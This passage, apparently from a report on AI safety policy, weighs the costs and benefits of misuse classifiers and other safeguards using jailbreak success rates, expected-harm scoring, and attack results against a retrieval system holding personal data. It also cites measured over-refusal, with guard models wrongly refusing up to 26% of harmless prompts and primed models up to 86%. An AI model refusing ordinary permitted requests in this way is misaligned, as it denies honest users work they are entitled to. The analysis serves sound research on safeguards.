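| 50% | 76% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |

This is more useful than a single threshold because it shows how much each improvement is worth. Suppose the classifier cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, and criminals would extort 100 companies a year whenever the attack was profitable, with each company losing $50,000. The classifier would then prevent about $1.7 million in losses per year on average. If open-weight models could do the same work after six months, the total benefit would be about $840,000.

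Suppose honest users send 10 million security-related requests during those six months, and each wrongly blocked request wastes $1 of someone's time. The classifier is worthwhile if it wrongly blocks fewer than 840,000 additional requests, or 8.4% of the total.

Published false refusal rates fall on both sides of this limit. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts on its own and 26% with a separate guard model. That 18-percentage-point increase would cost $1.8 million in the example, more than twice the benefit. But the final version of Anthropic's biology classifier refused 0.05% of real users' requests, which would cost $5,000.

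Security professionals would probably see a rate between these figures, since their work resembles an attack more than ordinary traffic does. The rate also depends on the test set. In the same study, a prompt that primed the model to refuse led to false refusals on 39% of one harmless test set and 86% of another. The developer should therefore measure false refusals on its own users' security requests before deciding.

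### Weighting harms by how easy they are

Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, propose a simpler way to compare jailbreaks:

expected harm = severity × chance that the user carries out the harm

They assume that the chance falls as the execution cost rises. This cost covers the money, skill, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved in acting on an answer, but not the price of getting the answer. A language model scored severity and execution cost on scales up to 5. On a sample of 115 prompts, its cost scores matched human labels exactly 68% of the time and were within one point 96% of the time.

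Chen and colleagues found that models refuse costly threats more reliably than cheap ones. For severity 3 requests to one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the success rate fell from 34.4% at the lowest cost level to 0% at the highest. In Llama 3.2 3B, the internal signal associated with refusal generally rose with severity but did not rise steadily with cost.

They conclude that models are weakest where real misuse is most common. Harmful prompts in two collections of real conversations had average cost scores of 1.13 and 1.35, while those in four standard benchmarks averaged about 1.5 times as high. This is a good reason to include more harms with low cost scores in benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that developers protect against the wrong things, because the result depends on how the scores translate into actual harm.

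Suppose each additional cost level halves the chance that the user succeeds. The table compares a common scam (severity 2, cost 1) with a weapon that threatens civilisation (severity 5, cost 5).

| How bad each severity level is | Expected harm of the scam | Expected harm of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its score | 2 | 0.3 |
| 100 times as bad as the level below | 100 | 6,250,000 |

If the severity score is used directly as the measure of harm, the scam is more than six times as dangerous as the weapon, but a threat to civilisation then counts as only 2.5 times as bad as a scam. If each severity level is instead 100 times as bad as the one below, the weapon is 62,500 times as dangerous as the scam, and developers are right to concentrate on it despite its difficulty.

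The formula also leaves out the number of attackers, the number of people each output reaches and the available substitutes. Under the formula, a scam email has the same expected harm whether one person or a million people receive it. Chen and colleagues' measure could help a developer choose test questions, but the developer cannot use it to set a tolerable success rate.

### The return on a safeguard

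Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, estimate how much money a safeguard saves:

return = (expected loss without the safeguard − expected loss with it) / cost of the safeguard

Researchers built a question-answering system around a small DeepSeek model and gave it made-up names and social security numbers. They then ran five kinds of attack, including attempts to extract this personal data. They estimated an attack's chance of success as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts, so the estimate is never exactly zero. They combined these estimates with losses based on an industry report about data breaches.

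| Safeguard | Expected loss | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Removing personal details from retrieved documents | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Filtering answers with NeMo Guardrails | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The five cents that NeMo Guardrails appeared to save are probably simulation noise. None of the five attacks succeeded less often with the filter, and one succeeded slightly more often, so the filter should have saved nothing.

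The other returns depend on how often attacks happen. Moulton and colleagues compare the losses from one attack of each kind with a yearly cost of $30,000. Access control would return about $98 per dollar spent if each kind of attack happened ten times a year, but only 98 cents, a loss, if each happened once every ten years.

The comparison of the safeguards' effects on losses assumes that they all cost the same. Real costs could change the ranking. If removing personal details cost $10,000, it would return almost $18 per dollar spent, a higher return than access control would give at $30,000.

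The calculation also leaves out the cost of blocking honest requests. The researchers simulated access control by making all the personal data unavailable. In a real company, some employees need that data, and a safeguard that locked them out would cost the company far more than its purchase price. With that cost included, the formula would be a good way to carry out the last step of the threshold procedure.

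### When the loss figures are unreliable

The main objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the inputs well enough. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how bad the data on losses can be. If researchers survey 1,000 people and scale the answers up to 200 million, every dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

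Honest mistakes don't cancel out, because a survey respondent can overstate a loss without limit but cannot report less than zero. Two answers in a 2006 American survey would have tripled the estimated cost of identity theft if the researchers hadn't excluded them. Lying also distorts the results more when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the people who report a loss are lying.

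Even when survey respondents report their losses accurately, the mean can be unreliable because a few victims lose most of the money. In one 2007 phishing survey, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857. An attacker's expected income depends on the mean, which is less reliable than the median.

More recent estimates are still very uncertain. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *‘What a fool I was’*, put reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, while estimates of the true total exceed $500 billion a year. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their figure includes spending on defence and relies partly on victim surveys. They warn that the data are too poor to show directly how much AI adds to the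 total.

The worldwide cost is uncertain, but safeguards would have to remove most of the added harm across a wide range of estimates. Starting from the $500 billion figure, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. Safeguards could let through only about 1.5% of that harm if the total is to stay below $1 billion. That share would rise to about 7% if the worldwide cost is $100 billion and fall to 0.7% if it is $1 trillion.

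The exact target is therefore unreliable, but the added harm exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. Their central estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to fall to $1 billion. An error that large is possible, because they chose many of the other inputs themselves and did not subtract the benefits of AI to defenders. They calculate that about $18 billion of added harm would remain even if defenders cancelled out all of the harm from low-skill attacks.

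The estimated loss per victim in the extortion example could also be wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error wouldn't affect the break-even rate, which depends on what the criminals earn, but it would change the estimated benefit of the classifier.

| Loss per company | Benefit of the classifier | False refusals that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $84,000 | 0.84% |
| $50,000 | $840,000 | 8.4% |
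| $500,000 | $8.4 million | 84% |

A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests is worthwhile in every row, so the developer can adopt it without better data on losses. One that blocks an additional 18% is worthwhile only in the bottom row, so the developer would need to know much more about what victims lose, or find a way to block fewer honest users.
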